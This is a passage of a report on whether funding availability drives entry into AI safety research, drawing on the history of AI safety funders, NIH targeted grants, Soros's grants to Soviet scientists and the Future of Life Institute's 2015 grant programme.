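# Funding availability as a driver of entry into AI safety research

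## How money could bring researchers into AI safety

AI safety research is work on keeping advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Most of it is technical. Researchers test what a system can do before its release, study how it works inside, train it to follow its users' intentions, and build monitors for the cases where that training fails. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which more than 100 contributors from 13 countries drew up, divides the field into risk assessment, the development of trustworthy systems, control of systems already in use, and "societal resilience", meaning preparation for the failures and misuse that these measures don't prevent.

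Since 2015, private donors, companies and governments have spent growing sums on AI safety research, and the number of people doing it has also grown. It is hard to tell whether the funding attracted them, because a startling new AI model or a famous scientist's warning can prompt donors to give and researchers to join the field at the same time.

AI safety research takes place in several settings, which depend on outside money to very different degrees. University professors and their doctoral students do some of it. AI companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind pay safety teams out of their own budgets. They have commercial reasons to do so, though *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) adds that the values of staff and leaders may lead them to do more than those reasons would. Governments run institutes in Britain, Japan and South Korea, among other countries.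 Nonprofits rely largely on donations. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), for example, names several foundations that fund a single research group. Some people work independently, from one grant to the next. Someone can therefore join a company's safety team without applying for a grant, although a donor may have paid for the training that got them the job.

### Who pays

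Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running list for people seeking or giving money, covers most of the private funders now active:

- Coefficient Giving, which changed its name from Open Philanthropy in November 2025, is the largest, and spends mainly the money of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna.
- The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes the money of Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and since 2026 some of Moskovitz's too.
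- Longview Philanthropy advises wealthy donors and recommends grants to them.
- Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, pays mostly for academic research.
- The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI, has a programme on AI resilience, one of the causes covered by a $25 billion pledge that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) records.
- Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit, supports work on misuse, on cooperation between AI systems and on their welfare.
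- The Astralis Foundation pools donations for work in Asia and Europe.
- The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which the former portfolio manager JueYan Zhang started, fills urgent gaps.
- The Long-Term Future Fund made small grants, many to individuals, from 2017 until it closed in August 2026; the Transformative AI Fund has taken its place.
- BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, began making grants to newcomers at scale in 2026.
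- Manifund runs a public platform on which donors and appointed "regrantors" choose projects.

Governments and companies also fund outside researchers. The UK AI Security Institute, the British government's AI testing and research body, runs the Alignment Project, a grant programme backed by other governments, foundations and AI companies. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has its own fund, which drew on money from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropists, according to its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. In 2015, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, ran an early open grant competition, largely with Elon Musk's money. The FTX Future Fund made grants from the cryptocurrency fortune of Sam Bankman-Fried and his colleagues for a few months in 2022, until their exchange failed.

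### Three accounts of money and interest

For these programmes, entry means that a person starts spending most of their working time on AI safety research, whether they come from study, another subject or another job. Money could lead to entry in three ways.

Money may create interest in AI safety. A machine learning professor who has never thought about the dangers of AI might see a request for proposals (a funder's open call that names the research it wants), read up on the subject in order to apply, and stay in the field. Or money may follow interest, if arguments and new AI models persuade researchers first and donors then fund work already under way. Third, money may let interested people act. They may want to do the research but need an income, have a supervisor with other plans, or lack computers to run experiments on. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* leans towards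 this third explanation because research needs staff, computing power, equipment and offices, which all cost money.

The accounts differ in what one should expect to see.

| Account | Timing | Who applies | When the money stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money creates interest | Funding comes first; interest and entry come after it | People with no earlier record in the subject | They go back to their old subject or on to the next well-funded one |
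| Money follows interest | Interest and entry come first; funding comes after them | People already doing the work | Most carry on, with other employers or in their existing posts |
| Money lets interested people act | Interest comes first, then funding, with entry close behind | People who have read, taken courses or volunteered, but earn their living elsewhere | They leave full-time research, stay interested, and return if new money appears |

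The timing of events across the field gives some support to each account. Sympathy for the subject was common early. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reports that 68% of surveyed machine learning researchers wanted the field to give AI safety more priority, compared with 47% in a similar 2016 survey. The two surveys may have defined safety differently, though, and agreeing with a survey question takes no commitment. Some of the funding also came early. Coefficient Giving's *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* dates its first support to 2015 and describes an initial focus on building institutions and training people.

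Publications took off much later. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a count of papers at machine learning and AI ethics conferences, found 34 on safety in 2020 and 1,282 in 2025, with the sharpest upturn between 2023 (160 papers) and 2024 (580). If money creates interest, the delay could reflect the years it takes to train a researcher. But the growth could also support the view that interest attracts money, since ChatGPT came out in late 2022 and drew researchers' attention without grants. The largest funder, Coefficient Giving, was also behind for part of this period. While still called Open Philanthropy, it conceded that it had been slow to act on the rising value of technical safety work and was "playing catch-up".

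Applications seem to be better evidence because they record who sought funding and when. Open Philanthropy chose the four doctoral students in its 2021 fellowship class from 397 applicants, and Manifund reports 581 applications for 33 grants in a small 2026 round. This excess demand is some evidence against the idea that funders merely pay for work already under way. But many applicants may simply want a fellowship, and applying can take little effort. An application for one of BlueDot's smaller grants takes about 15 minutes. What applicants were doing in the year before they applied is more informative, and what rejected applicants did afterwards is more informative still. If most rejected applicants went into AI safety anyway, lack of money was not what had held them back.

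The third test, stopping the money, is rarely clean because other things tend to change at the same time. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Austin Chen (2026), who founded Manifund, asks what would happen to safety funding if the leading AI companies lost 80% of their value, and suspects that the main donors' fortunes depend heavily on AI. A commenter replied that funding might also matter less then. A crash would remove both the money and much of the reason for alarm, so researchers who then left could be responding to either.

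The effect of new money would also be hard to isolate. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that the head of Coefficient Giving expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI go public. If that money comes, it will come while AI is heavily in the news, which could also draw researchers into the field. A cleaner test would be a funder failing for reasons unrelated to AI, and the collapse of FTX in 2022 came close to that.

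### Four channels

Most directly, a grant can buy time. According to Manifund, BlueDot offers Career Transition Grants of up to $200,000 to people switching to full-time work on AI safety or biosecurity, and decides in 12 days on average. Halcyon Futures, which helps start new organisations, offers up to $500,000. Such grants are unusual in science. The economist Kyle Myers knew of none meant to let scientists change their laboratory's focus. Funders almost always expect their money to produce research, Myers (2019) wrote in *Scientist led or mission oriented*. Yet in *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) used data from the US National Institutes of Health to estimate that moving a scientist even to a marginally different topic takes a substantial sum.

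A transition grant directly addresses that cost. It fits best with the view that money lets interested people act, because few people who are indifferent to a subject will leave a secure job for a year of funding.

Paying for training reaches people earlier in life, and the results take longer to appear. The four fellows of 2021 were to receive about $1 million between them over five years, so a count of researchers in 2022 would have shown almost none of the effect. Training also needs teachers, and their number cannot be increased quickly with more funding. MATS Research, which runs a mentoring programme for newcomers, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and concluded that senior researchers were the bottleneck. Even where funding exists, each of them can supervise only so many juniors before quality drops, so organisations hire people who need little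 supervision. MATS asks donors to support its own training, which gives it an interest in this conclusion, and its evidence was impressions from conversations rather than measurements. The mechanism is still plausible, and it matters for judging any stipend programme, because if the number of places with mentors is fixed, doubling the stipends mostly increases the number of people waiting for one.

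Funding also affects people who never receive it. *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) suggested that many AI researchers had come to associate talk of AI risk with Hollywood pseudoscience, and noted concern about the field's reputation. That association makes the subject a career risk for a young academic hoping for a permanent post. A grant from a national research council, or from a foundation that colleagues respect, makes the subject look respectable and so reduces the risk for everyone in the department. Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, is setting up an institute with $10 million from Coefficient Giving, and that funding may have the same effect on other mathematicians.

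AI safety also gains respectability from sources other than money. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) tries to recruit mathematicians with theorems and open problems, sorted by field. Of the safety papers counted in *Whose Safety?*, 97.1% appeared at mainstream conferences. So there is probably less stigma for money to remove than there was in 2015.

The fourth channel is relabelling, in which researchers describe work they would have done anyway as safety research in order to be paid for it. This enlarges the field only in name, but it is understandably tempting because changing subject is hard. The same thing happened in nanotechnology when governments began putting billions into it. Eric Drexler, who had popularised the word, complained in *Nano a gigantic label* (2003) that work scientists had been doing for decades was getting a new name. In *The irresistible rise of nano-gizmology*,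 a scientist considers what nanoscientists would do if the funding dried up, and the first thought is that nothing would change, because they would relabel their work again.

Economists have measured relabelling in at least one setting. *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* estimates that relabelled expenses made up 24.2% of the research spending that firms reported under a Chinese tax incentive. The figure for companies cutting their tax bills does not carry over to professors writing grant proposals, but it shows that a reported total can include both real and sham growth.

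Researchers can relabel their existing work as AI safety because the field is loosely defined. The 2021 survey of machine learning researchers described it as, among other things, making AI systems "more robust" and "more trustworthy", and many people in machine learning could say that of their work without changing their experiments. Some who relabel their work to get funding may later turn to the problems the funder had in mind, but they have not entered the field until they do.

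### Counting the people whom money brought in

Counterfactual entry is entry that would not have happened without the funding in question. The elasticity of entry relates the growth of a field to the growth of its funding:

elasticity of entry = percentage rise in researchers ÷ percentage rise in funding

If funding for a hypothetical field of 100 researchers doubles and the field later grows to 130, the apparent elasticity is 30% ÷ 100%, or 0.3. But if 12 of the 30 newcomers would have come anyway because a new AI model had alarmed them, and another 8 only relabelled their existing work, the money brought in the other 10. Counterfactual entry is then 10% of the original field, and the elasticity is 10% ÷ 100%, or 0.1.

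The correction should lower a donor's estimate of what the money achieved. If annual funding in this field rose from $10 million to $20 million, the extra spending would come to about $333,000 a year for each newcomer, but $1 million a year for each newcomer who came because of the money.

In practice, the 12 who came because of the money are harder to count than the 30. Grantees who are asked whether they would have come anyway may overstate how much the grant mattered, since many of them hope for another. It is better to compare people who narrowly won funding with people who narrowly missed it, but funders seldom publish what happened to those who missed it. Some of the 12 might also have come two years later without the money, in which case it added two years of work from each of them rather than a whole career. And if donors doubled their budget because they saw that those 12 were already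 on their way, the researchers partly caused the increase in funding.

The lower figure can also be an underestimate. A count that follows only grantees leaves out researchers who joined because a nearby colleague's grant had made the subject respectable, and if it is taken after one year, it also omits doctoral students still in training.

An elasticity of 0.1 also doesn't completely separate the three accounts. If money only followed interest, the corrected figure would be close to zero. But the 10 people the money brought in might have been persuaded by a grant to care about AI safety, or they might have cared for years and finally been able to afford to work on it. The elasticity would be the same in both cases. The two groups would differ in what they were doing before they applied and where they go when the grant runs out.

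## What paying scientists to change subject has achieved in other fields

AI safety funders seldom publish applicant records, but such records exist in biomedicine. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research, keeps them on everyone who applies, and Myers used them to estimate what it costs to get a scientist to change subject. George Soros's grants to Soviet scientists in 1993 provide evidence on a slightly different question, whether money keeps people in research when they would otherwise leave.

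### The price of a new subject

Most NIH grants go to projects that scientists think up themselves. The agency also issues targeted calls, the equivalent of an AI safety donor's request for proposals. Each sets aside roughly $2 million to $3 million for a narrow topic, such as therapies for opioid abuse or brain tumours in children. NIH staff told Myers that they use these calls to fill "portfolio gaps", areas in which the agency has no active grants.

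To put a price on moving, Myers first needed a measure of distance between subjects. The National Library of Medicine already had an algorithm for judging how closely two documents are related, and it works by adding up the topics they share:

similarity of a and b = sum over all topics of (weight of the topic in a × weight of the topic in b)

The algorithm gives a topic more weight if it appears often in a document and is rare in the literature as a whole. The factor for rarity is 1/√f, where f is the topic's overall frequency. Multiplying the two documents' weights makes this factor 1/f, so a shared topic that is 100 times rarer adds 100 times as much to the similarity score, other things being equal. Two papers on the Zika virus therefore score as much more similar than two papers that share only the use of mice. Myers ran the algorithm on the text of each call and on the scientists' earlier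 publications.

Myers illustrates these units with projects that an outsider would all call virology. If a team has just tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys, developing a vaccine against the monkey relative of HIV would be about as large a change as an average NIH applicant's next project. A trial of a dengue vaccine in the same animals would be one standard deviation closer, and a new method for tracking genetic changes in viruses would be one standard deviation further away.

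Myers then examined which scientists applied to which calls, using 20.2 million pairings of a scientist with a call. The scientist applied in about one pairing in 1,800. In the model, the chance of applying depends on how similar the call is to the scientist's past work, how much money is on offer and how many rivals the scientist expects. The expected number of rivals can't be observed directly, so Myers predicted each person's chance of applying from the other factors and added up the predictions for everyone else. The price of moving is then the extra money needed to keep a scientist just as likely to apply when a call is less similar to their past work.

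Targeted funding calls mostly attract scientists whose past work is already close to the topic, and this similarity matters far more than money. In one version of the model, a call one standard deviation more similar to a scientist's past work raised the chance of an application by 0.175 percentage points, while one standard deviation more money raised it by 0.041. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top percentile of similarity has roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

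In a 2018 draft, Myers estimated that getting scientists to change subject by one standard deviation would take a fourfold increase in funds, or an extra $1 million a year. For the Zika team, one standard deviation is the difference between going on to dengue and going on to the monkey virus. Myers restated the figure a year later, writing that scientists would need expected funding of roughly $4 million, more than any of the NIH's usual grants pays, to change their science by 30%, a common amount in the data. An even chance of winning $8 million would count as $4 million in expected funding.

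These figures are best treated as orders of magnitude. If the NIH picks topics that scientists neglect because they find them dull or unpromising, then the estimate includes the money needed to overcome that reluctance as well as the cost of moving to a distant subject. Requests from Congress push the estimate down, since Congress tends to ask for work on diseases with strong lobbies and good scientific prospects. Some of the cost is also specific to laboratory biology, where a single piece of equipment routinely costs more than $100,000.

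### Whether the work really changes

A scientist can win a targeted grant without changing their research much. To test for this, Myers compared applicants whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of winning differed because of unrelated limits on the NIH's budget. The winners published more than the losers, and their papers were closer to the goals of the call for proposals. Both effects faded after four to five years, about the length of a standard NIH grant. On average, then, the calls led to a few years of work on a topic but did not permanently change what the scientists studied.

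That comparison also partly checks for relabelling. A scientist who kept the old project but rewrote the abstract in the call's vocabulary would look to a text-comparison algorithm like one who had moved. Relabelled applications would therefore make moving seem cheaper than it is. Published papers are harder to fake than proposals, and the winners' papers did shift, so some of the change was probably real. But grantees also have reason to mention their funder's topic in print, and comparing texts can't show how much of the shift was in the experiments.

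Better evidence on relabelling comes from company accounts, as in the study of Chinese tax incentives, because an expense that a firm reclassifies as research has to disappear from another category. Grant-funded science has no equivalent record. The complaints about nanotechnology are plausible and come from people who were there, but they don't establish what share of the growth was sham.

Changing subject can also lower the quality of a researcher's work. *The pivot penalty in research*, which Ryan Hill, Yian Yin and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2025, measured how much the sources cited in a researcher's new paper differ from those cited in their earlier papers. Across millions of papers and patents, impact fell steeply as the difference grew. Some of this drop may reflect who chooses to move, perhaps because people change subject when their old work is going badly. But the drop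 also appeared among researchers who turned to COVID-19, few of whom can have planned the move. A count of new entrants therefore overstates what a funder has gained, at least at first, because a professor in their first year on an unfamiliar problem is not yet as productive as someone who has worked on it for ten.

### Grants that kept Soviet scientists at work

After the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, public money for science almost disappeared, and many researchers at times went unpaid. In December 1992 George Soros pledged $100 million over two years to support them. His International Science Foundation began by giving $500 each, about a year's salary, to more than 26,000 scientists in basic research. Applicants had to certify that they intended to spend most of 1993 on their research, but nobody checked whether they did.

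Soros wanted to distribute the money quickly, so he used a crude eligibility rule that required at least three papers in qualifying journals since 1988. In *Saving Soviet Science*, the economist Ina Ganguli (2011) used this rule to study the grant's effect. For example, two Moscow physicists of similar age and the same specialty might each have published two papers in 1992 and one some years before. If one's earlier paper came out in 1988 and the other's in 1987, only the first physicist was eligible. Scientists just above and below the cutoff should be much the same in other respects, so a gap that opens between them after 1993 is probably due to the grant.

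Not everyone who qualified applied, and crossing the line raised the share of scientists with a grant by only 15 percentage points. Ganguli therefore scaled up the differences at the line to get the effect on those who actually received the money:

- Publications between 1994 and 1997 rose by 1.9 per scientist, from a baseline of 1.7.
- Publications between 1998 and 2002 rose by 2.9, from a baseline of 1.9.
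- The share still in science between 1998 and 2002 rose by 40 percentage points, from a baseline of 50%.

At $500 a grant, the last of these results implies a cost of $1,250 for each additional scientist who stayed ($500 ÷ 0.4), or two and a half years' pay at local rates. That is far less than the $1 million a year that Myers estimated it would take to nudge an American biologist towards a neighbouring topic.

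The size of the effect is somewhat uncertain. Only 543 scientists in the sample had just reached the threshold, of whom 141 received the grant, and multiplying a difference by six or seven also multiplies its errors. "In science" means having published at least one paper in the period, so a physicist who kept a laboratory job but published nothing counts as having left. The direction of the effect is more certain. When Ganguli repeated the analysis at a threshold of four papers, where people on both sides were eligible, the jump in publications disappeared. In a simpler comparison without the scaling, eligibility alone raised publications by 20% a year. Ganguli (2017), the journal version of *Saving Soviet Science*, again reports that the grants more than doubled publications at the margin and kept scientists in research, with long-lasting effects.

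The results also differed by place. Outside Moscow the grant had a large effect on whether people stayed in science, and in Moscow it had none. Ganguli had predicted this from a simple model of job choice, in which scientists stay if research offers them a better life than the alternatives. Moscow had higher wages, more private employers and more foreign organisations handing out money, so $500 was less likely to tip the balance. (It did seem to keep Muscovites from emigrating. Among those who went on publishing, the share who moved abroad fell by 32 percentage points.)

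The availability of other funding may also explain why grants in rich countries usually appear to have little effect. An NIH grant worth about $1.7 million led to only one additional paper over five years, apparently because many of the unsuccessful applicants found another funder. Grants have the most effect where there are many trained people and very little money to pay them. Soros, for example, paid about $100 for each extra paper, by Ganguli's rough calculation.

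### What happened after the NIH budget doubled

Myers and Ganguli follow individual scientists, but a funder that enlarges a whole field also changes how many people will compete for the next round of grants. This happened in American biomedicine after Congress doubled the NIH's annual budget between 1998 and 2003, from about $14 billion to $27 billion. Laboratories used the money to hire doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers. Then the budget stopped growing, just as many of those recruits were ready to apply for their own grants. Within a few years, the share of applications that the NIH funded fell from around 30% to around 20%. The doubling also had not lowered the average age at which scientists won their first major grant, which was about 42.

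The NIH doubling has no comparison case, so nobody can say precisely what would have happened without it. Still, simple arithmetic makes a squeeze hard to avoid. If each of 100 laboratory heads trains ten people over a career, a field of constant size has room for only one in ten of those trainees to run a laboratory. While the budget is growing, the odds look much better, and students plan accordingly.

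Young scientists also seem to change their plans quickly when the outlook worsens. The Harvard Gazette's *Survey of young researchers raises concerns over future of science in U.S.* (2026) reports that a third of young scientists who had been planning careers in academic research changed their minds in the spring of 2025. The government was then tightening both science funding and the rules for foreign students, so the survey can't isolate the effect of money. It also shows changes in plans, not in jobs. The courts had at least initially delayed those policies, so many respondents were probably reacting to funding they expected to lose rather than funding they had already lost.

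### What this predicts for AI safety

Taken at face value, Myers's numbers are discouraging for anyone hoping to bring established scientists into AI safety. BlueDot's largest Career Transition Grants, at $200,000, are a fifth of the extra money a biologist would want each year for a modest change of topic. Such grants can work only if the recipients' current work is close to AI safety or they already want to move into the field.

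Many potential entrants to AI safety research would have to change subject only slightly. A machine learning researcher who starts testing models for dangerous behaviour can keep the same programming tools, computers and conferences, and needs no new laboratory. The funding needed to attract machine learning researchers should therefore be well below the NIH figures, while the amount needed for a chemist or a lawyer should be closer to them. But researchers in nearby fields can also easily relabel their existing work as safety research. Because targeted calls attract mainly these researchers, a large number of applications is weak evidence of how many people the money has moved.

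Age should also matter a great deal. Myers studied people with laboratories, reputations and past papers, whereas much of the money for entry into AI safety goes to students and recent graduates, who have less to give up. Ganguli cites work by the economist Richard Freeman showing that the number of American physics students responded strongly to physicists' pay, and contrasts it with other research suggesting that the supply of trained scientists may hardly respond to money. If AI safety is similar, entry will respond more strongly to fellowships than to grants for professors. But fellowships could also train a cohort for jobs that exist only while budgets keep rising, a risk that biomedicine ran.

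Outside pay is the hardest part of the comparison to apply to AI safety. People who can do AI safety research can often earn far more at a technology company than any grant would pay, so they resemble the Muscovites, but with even better outside offers. Ganguli's results suggest that a stipend should do little to retain someone with such an offer, and much more to retain someone in a country or at a career stage where good offers are scarce. However, AI companies also employ safety researchers. A grantee who leaves for Anthropic or Google DeepMind may continue the same research on a better salary, whereas a Soviet physicist who took a job in trade was lost to physics. Counting only the grantees who stay on grants would miss people who continue their research at a company.

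The effects of the NIH grants faded, while those of the Soviet grants lasted, even though the Soviet grants were tiny. The most likely reason is that Soros's grantees already wanted to do their research and only needed to get through a bad year, whereas the NIH was paying people to do work they wouldn't otherwise have chosen. If the same holds in AI safety, professors who enter through an open call will probably publish on the subject for about as long as the grant lasts and then return to their earlier work, unless they come to prefer AI safety. People who had long wanted to do the research but couldn't afford to will probably still be doing it years later.

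## The Future of Life Institute grants of 2015

In 2015 the Future of Life Institute ran the first open competition for AI safety grants, and many of the winners were professors with established research programmes. Their later work is an early test of whether academics who apply for grants on a funder's chosen topic keep working on it after the funding ends.

### From a conference to 37 grants

On 2 January 2015 about 80 AI researchers, company leaders and experts in economics, law and ethics met in Puerto Rico for a conference that the institute organised and Jaan Tallinn paid for. Few AI researchers had been thinking about safety beforehand, according to the institute's year-end newsletter, *2015* (Conn, 2015). By the end of the conference, nearly everyone there had signed an open letter calling for research to make AI "robust and beneficial", which more than 8,600 people eventually signed.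 Elon Musk then announced a $10 million donation to pay for such research. *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015) quotes his reason: "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important."

Musk therefore gave the money after researchers had expressed interest. But if Conn is right, much of that interest was only days old, and signing a letter takes very little effort.

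The Future of Life Institute issued its request for proposals on 22 January. Applicants first sent a summary of 300 to 500 words, a rough budget and a CV, and reviewers invited the best applicants to submit a full proposal of up to 15 pages. Nearly 300 researchers and teams applied. The institute's *2015 Annual Report* (2016) puts their combined requests at $105 million, about 15 times what was available. On 1 July the institute announced 37 awards worth about $7 million.

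Musk's donation supplied $6 million of the grant money and Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000, but the awards listed in the annual report add up to $6.7 million. A later page, the Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, gives the total as $6.5 million. The institute renewed its multi-year grants one year at a time and had warned that it would probably end or cut some of them, which may explain why the later figure is lower.

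One policy research centre at Oxford and Cambridge received $1.5 million. Four grants for conferences and training totalled about $450,000. The other 32 awards funded research projects and averaged $149,000, but several had little to do with technical safety. One, for example, supported a study of the economic effects of AI, and another a study of how people could keep control of autonomous weapons. The number of new teams doing technical safety research was therefore well below 37, the total number of awards.

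Open Philanthropy joined late, after its staff read the first-round applications with Dario Amodei, then one of its technical advisers and now the head of Anthropic, and concluded that $6 million would leave good proposals unfunded. About eight of the 37 winners were below the cut-off when Open Philanthropy decided to contribute, so it paid roughly $148,000 for each project it added.

Musk's donation had to be distributed in equal parts of $2 million a year for three years, so every one-year project would have left money unspent in the second and third years. Open Philanthropy's contribution could cover short projects, and its staff helped other applicants spread their budgets over three years.

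### Who could afford to take part

The Future of Life Institute wanted newcomers to apply. Its *Grants RFP Overview* (2015) said that applicants needed no earlier publications on the subject, and a separate list of answers for applicants said that they didn't need academic credentials either. The institute was also, in effect, asking for research that would not otherwise happen, since the overview said that a good candidate for one of these grants would generally be a poor candidate for money from the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of American academic science, or from DARPA, the US military's research agency.

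The financial terms made the grants unattractive to some people the Future of Life Institute might have wanted to fund. The institute capped overheads, the share of a grant that a university takes for buildings and administration, at 15%. American research universities often charge far more, and some applicants didn't know whether they should negotiate an exception with their administrators.

The institute advertised project grants of $100,000 to $500,000. It then told finalists, on the advice of its first-round reviewers, that proposals for less than $100,000 were more likely to succeed. GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015), which sets out Open Philanthropy's reasons for contributing, reports that several applicants considered withdrawing because the likely sums no longer justified the work of a full proposal. Those applicants stayed in, but some strong proposals from leading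 institutions dropped out between the rounds.

Deep learning, the technique behind nearly all of today's leading AI systems, was under-represented among the winners. GiveWell suggests that the small budgets may have been part of the reason, though Open Philanthropy never got to ask the people who withdrew. This is plausible because deep learning researchers were in great demand by 2015 and, like the Muscovites in Ganguli's study, could get money elsewhere. The institute had also ruled out paying for expensive computing facilities, which would have mattered more to them than to philosophers or logicians.

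Many of the three-year projects ended up with about $60,000 a year, which Open Philanthropy noted was less than it would expect one graduate student to cost. A professor can't move most of their working time to a new subject on that amount, so the grants can rarely have drawn the professors who received them into AI safety research. They were more likely to draw in the students and postdoctoral researchers whom the professors hired. But the grants were renewed yearly and a doctorate takes much longer than a year, and grantees told Open Philanthropy that one-year payments made it harder to plan their hiring.

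The sums are also far smaller than the extra $1 million a year that Myers estimates it takes to move a biologist to a neighbouring topic. Changing subject costs less in computer science, but probably not 16 times less. Grants of this size would probably attract people who already wanted to work on AI safety or whose research was already very close to it.

A small grant could do a lot for someone already committed to the work. AI Impacts, a project that studies when and how advanced AI might arrive, won $49,310. Grace (2015), in *New funding for AI Impacts*, reported that this and a further $8,700 from an Oxford institute would pay for one part-time researcher until September 2016, and that the project was "no longer in urgent need of support". The grant extended the project's funding by a year.

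### How much would have happened anyway

Open Philanthropy reviewed the programme's achievements a year and a half after the projects began. Its *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) describes 29 of the 37 grants in groups, without identifying the projects in each group. One group consists of grants to people and organisations in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and took up the risks of AI early.

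These descriptions allow a rough estimate of the share of projects that depended on the programme. The low count in the table below includes only the projects the reviewers called unlikely to have happened without the programme. The high count leaves out only the eight projects from effective altruism and one policy project, since the reviewers thought at least some of the policy work would have gone ahead anyway.

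| Open Philanthropy's description | Grants | Low count | High count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Particularly likely to help the field grow | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Promising, and unlikely to have happened otherwise | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Policy and strategy, with some projects likely anyway | 6 | 0 | 5 |
| Effective altruism, somewhat likely to do similar work anyway | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Training in rationality | 2 | 0 | 2 |
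| No description | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| **Total** | **37** | **9** | **28** |

Between 24% and 76% of the projects the programme funded would therefore not have happened without it. It awarded $6.7 million in total, or about $240,000 to $745,000 for each of those projects, compared with an average of $181,000 across all 37.

Even this wide range depends on uncertain judgements. Daniel Dewey, the Open Philanthropy programme officer who did much of the sorting, had relatively low confidence in it because nobody there had evaluated the projects in depth. The groups may also overlap, since a strategy project run by an effective altruist could belong to two of them, in which case more than eight grants went undescribed. And "somewhat likely" is far from certain, so a few of the eight projects from effective altruism may have needed the money.

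The reviewers were not independent either. Dewey had helped the institute run the competition before joining Open Philanthropy, Amodei had sat on the selection panel, and the institute's staff read the review before it was published. Open Philanthropy was nonetheless fairly critical of its own grant. Howie Lempel, who had handled it, thought the results were worth the money but was less sure they were worth the time he had spent.

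The estimate also counts projects, and the share of people whom the money brought into the field must be lower. A professor might run a project that wouldn't have existed without the grant, but spend one afternoon a week on it and the rest on other research. The project would add to safety research without making the professor a new entrant to the field.

Open Philanthropy's late contribution paid for about eight more projects further down the ranking. Comparing the later work of those eight applicants with that of the next eight would have given better evidence, in a small version of Ganguli's study of Soviet scientists. The institute kept the names of the 260 or so unsuccessful applicants confidential, as funders usually do, and there is no public account of what they did afterwards.

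### Old research under a new name

The Future of Life Institute anticipated relabelling. *An International Request for Proposals*, its answers to applicants' questions, includes a hypothetical researcher's question about whether to repackage a fairly mainstream research programme to fit the call. The institute replied that this would be "fishing for money" and that it would neither fund such proposals nor renew a grant made to one by mistake.

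By 2017 Open Philanthropy had become "somewhat more concerned" about projects that were about safety in name only and continued work the researchers would have done anyway. It gave no number and named nobody, so this is an informed opinion rather than a finding. But it had read the proposals and at least some of the grantees' first-year reports, and it had little reason to invent the problem because it had paid for part of the programme.

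The table gives a rough idea of how much relabelling could matter. Excluding the policy projects, the training and the grants to effective altruists leaves 21 of the 37 grants, most of which were probably for technical projects by mainstream academics. Open Philanthropy commented favourably on 13 of these and did not comment on the other eight. If all eight were relabelled, the high count would fall from 28 to 20, or 54% of the grants. We can only guess which projects were relabelled, but this suggests that the upper end of the range is too high.

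The rule was hard to enforce because the call was broad. It accepted "any project that focuses on making AI more robust and/or beneficial", and gave as an example proving that software meets its specification, which computer scientists had worked on for decades. Someone who proposed to continue that work was answering the call honestly, and a reviewer would have had to guess whether the work would have gone ahead with other funding.

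### Effects beyond the grantees

Open Philanthropy also credited the competition with making safety research look more legitimate and with prompting researchers in nearby fields to think about what they could contribute. It cited the institute's count of 43 peer-reviewed papers and 87 workshops. The papers are a reasonable return on $7 million spread over several years. The workshop count is weaker evidence of the grants' effect because it includes events that grantees only took part in, some of which would have happened without them.

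A few of those events did help bring people together. Jacob Steinhardt, a Stanford doctoral student with one of the training grants, used the programme's support for a workshop at the 2016 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the field's main meetings. Open Philanthropy thought the workshop had been good for the field, although Steinhardt was also one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers. Another grantee, Thomas Dietterich, attended an ICML workshop on reliable machine learning that June and afterwards thought a research community was "coalescing nicely" around such questions.

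The grants may also have influenced public funding. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor and grantee, argued for including wording similar to the institute's in an NSF call for research on AI systems that monitor themselves. Wording in an NSF call can reach far more researchers than 37 private grants. But the NSF official had approached Russell partly because of the open letter, which might have had the same effect without Musk's donation, and Open Philanthropy didn't know whether the grant competition had played any part. Open Philanthropy also suggested a link with a DARPA programme on AI systems that can explain their decisions, but admitted it had no specific evidence for one.

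The conference, the letter, the donation and the call all came within three weeks, so later counts of papers or workshops cannot separate the effect of the money from that of the publicity. The competition would have gone ahead without Open Philanthropy, which thought its own contribution had added relatively little to these wider benefits.

### Five grantees before and after

Russell received $342,727, the largest award for a single research project, to study how AI systems could learn and act on human values. He was already urging others to take up this research. In January 2015, before the institute had chosen any grantees, he spoke about the long-term future of AI to about 500 people at a major AI conference. He went on to lead the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley.

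Owain Evans of Oxford won $227,212 for a project on inferring people's values from their actions. People procrastinate, act on impulse and plan badly, so an AI system that treats every choice as a sign of what someone wants will misjudge their values. In 2018 Evans won a further $225,000 from the institute for a different approach to safety, extending human reasoning so that it could keep up with more capable systems. The grants seem to have supported his continuing commitment to the field.

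Dietterich, of Oregon State University, was president of the main association of AI researchers. In a university press release soon after Musk's donation, he welcomed the money but said the idea of machines setting out to exterminate humanity was closer to science fiction than to fact. He thought the realistic dangers were ordinary mistakes, breakdowns and cyberattacks.

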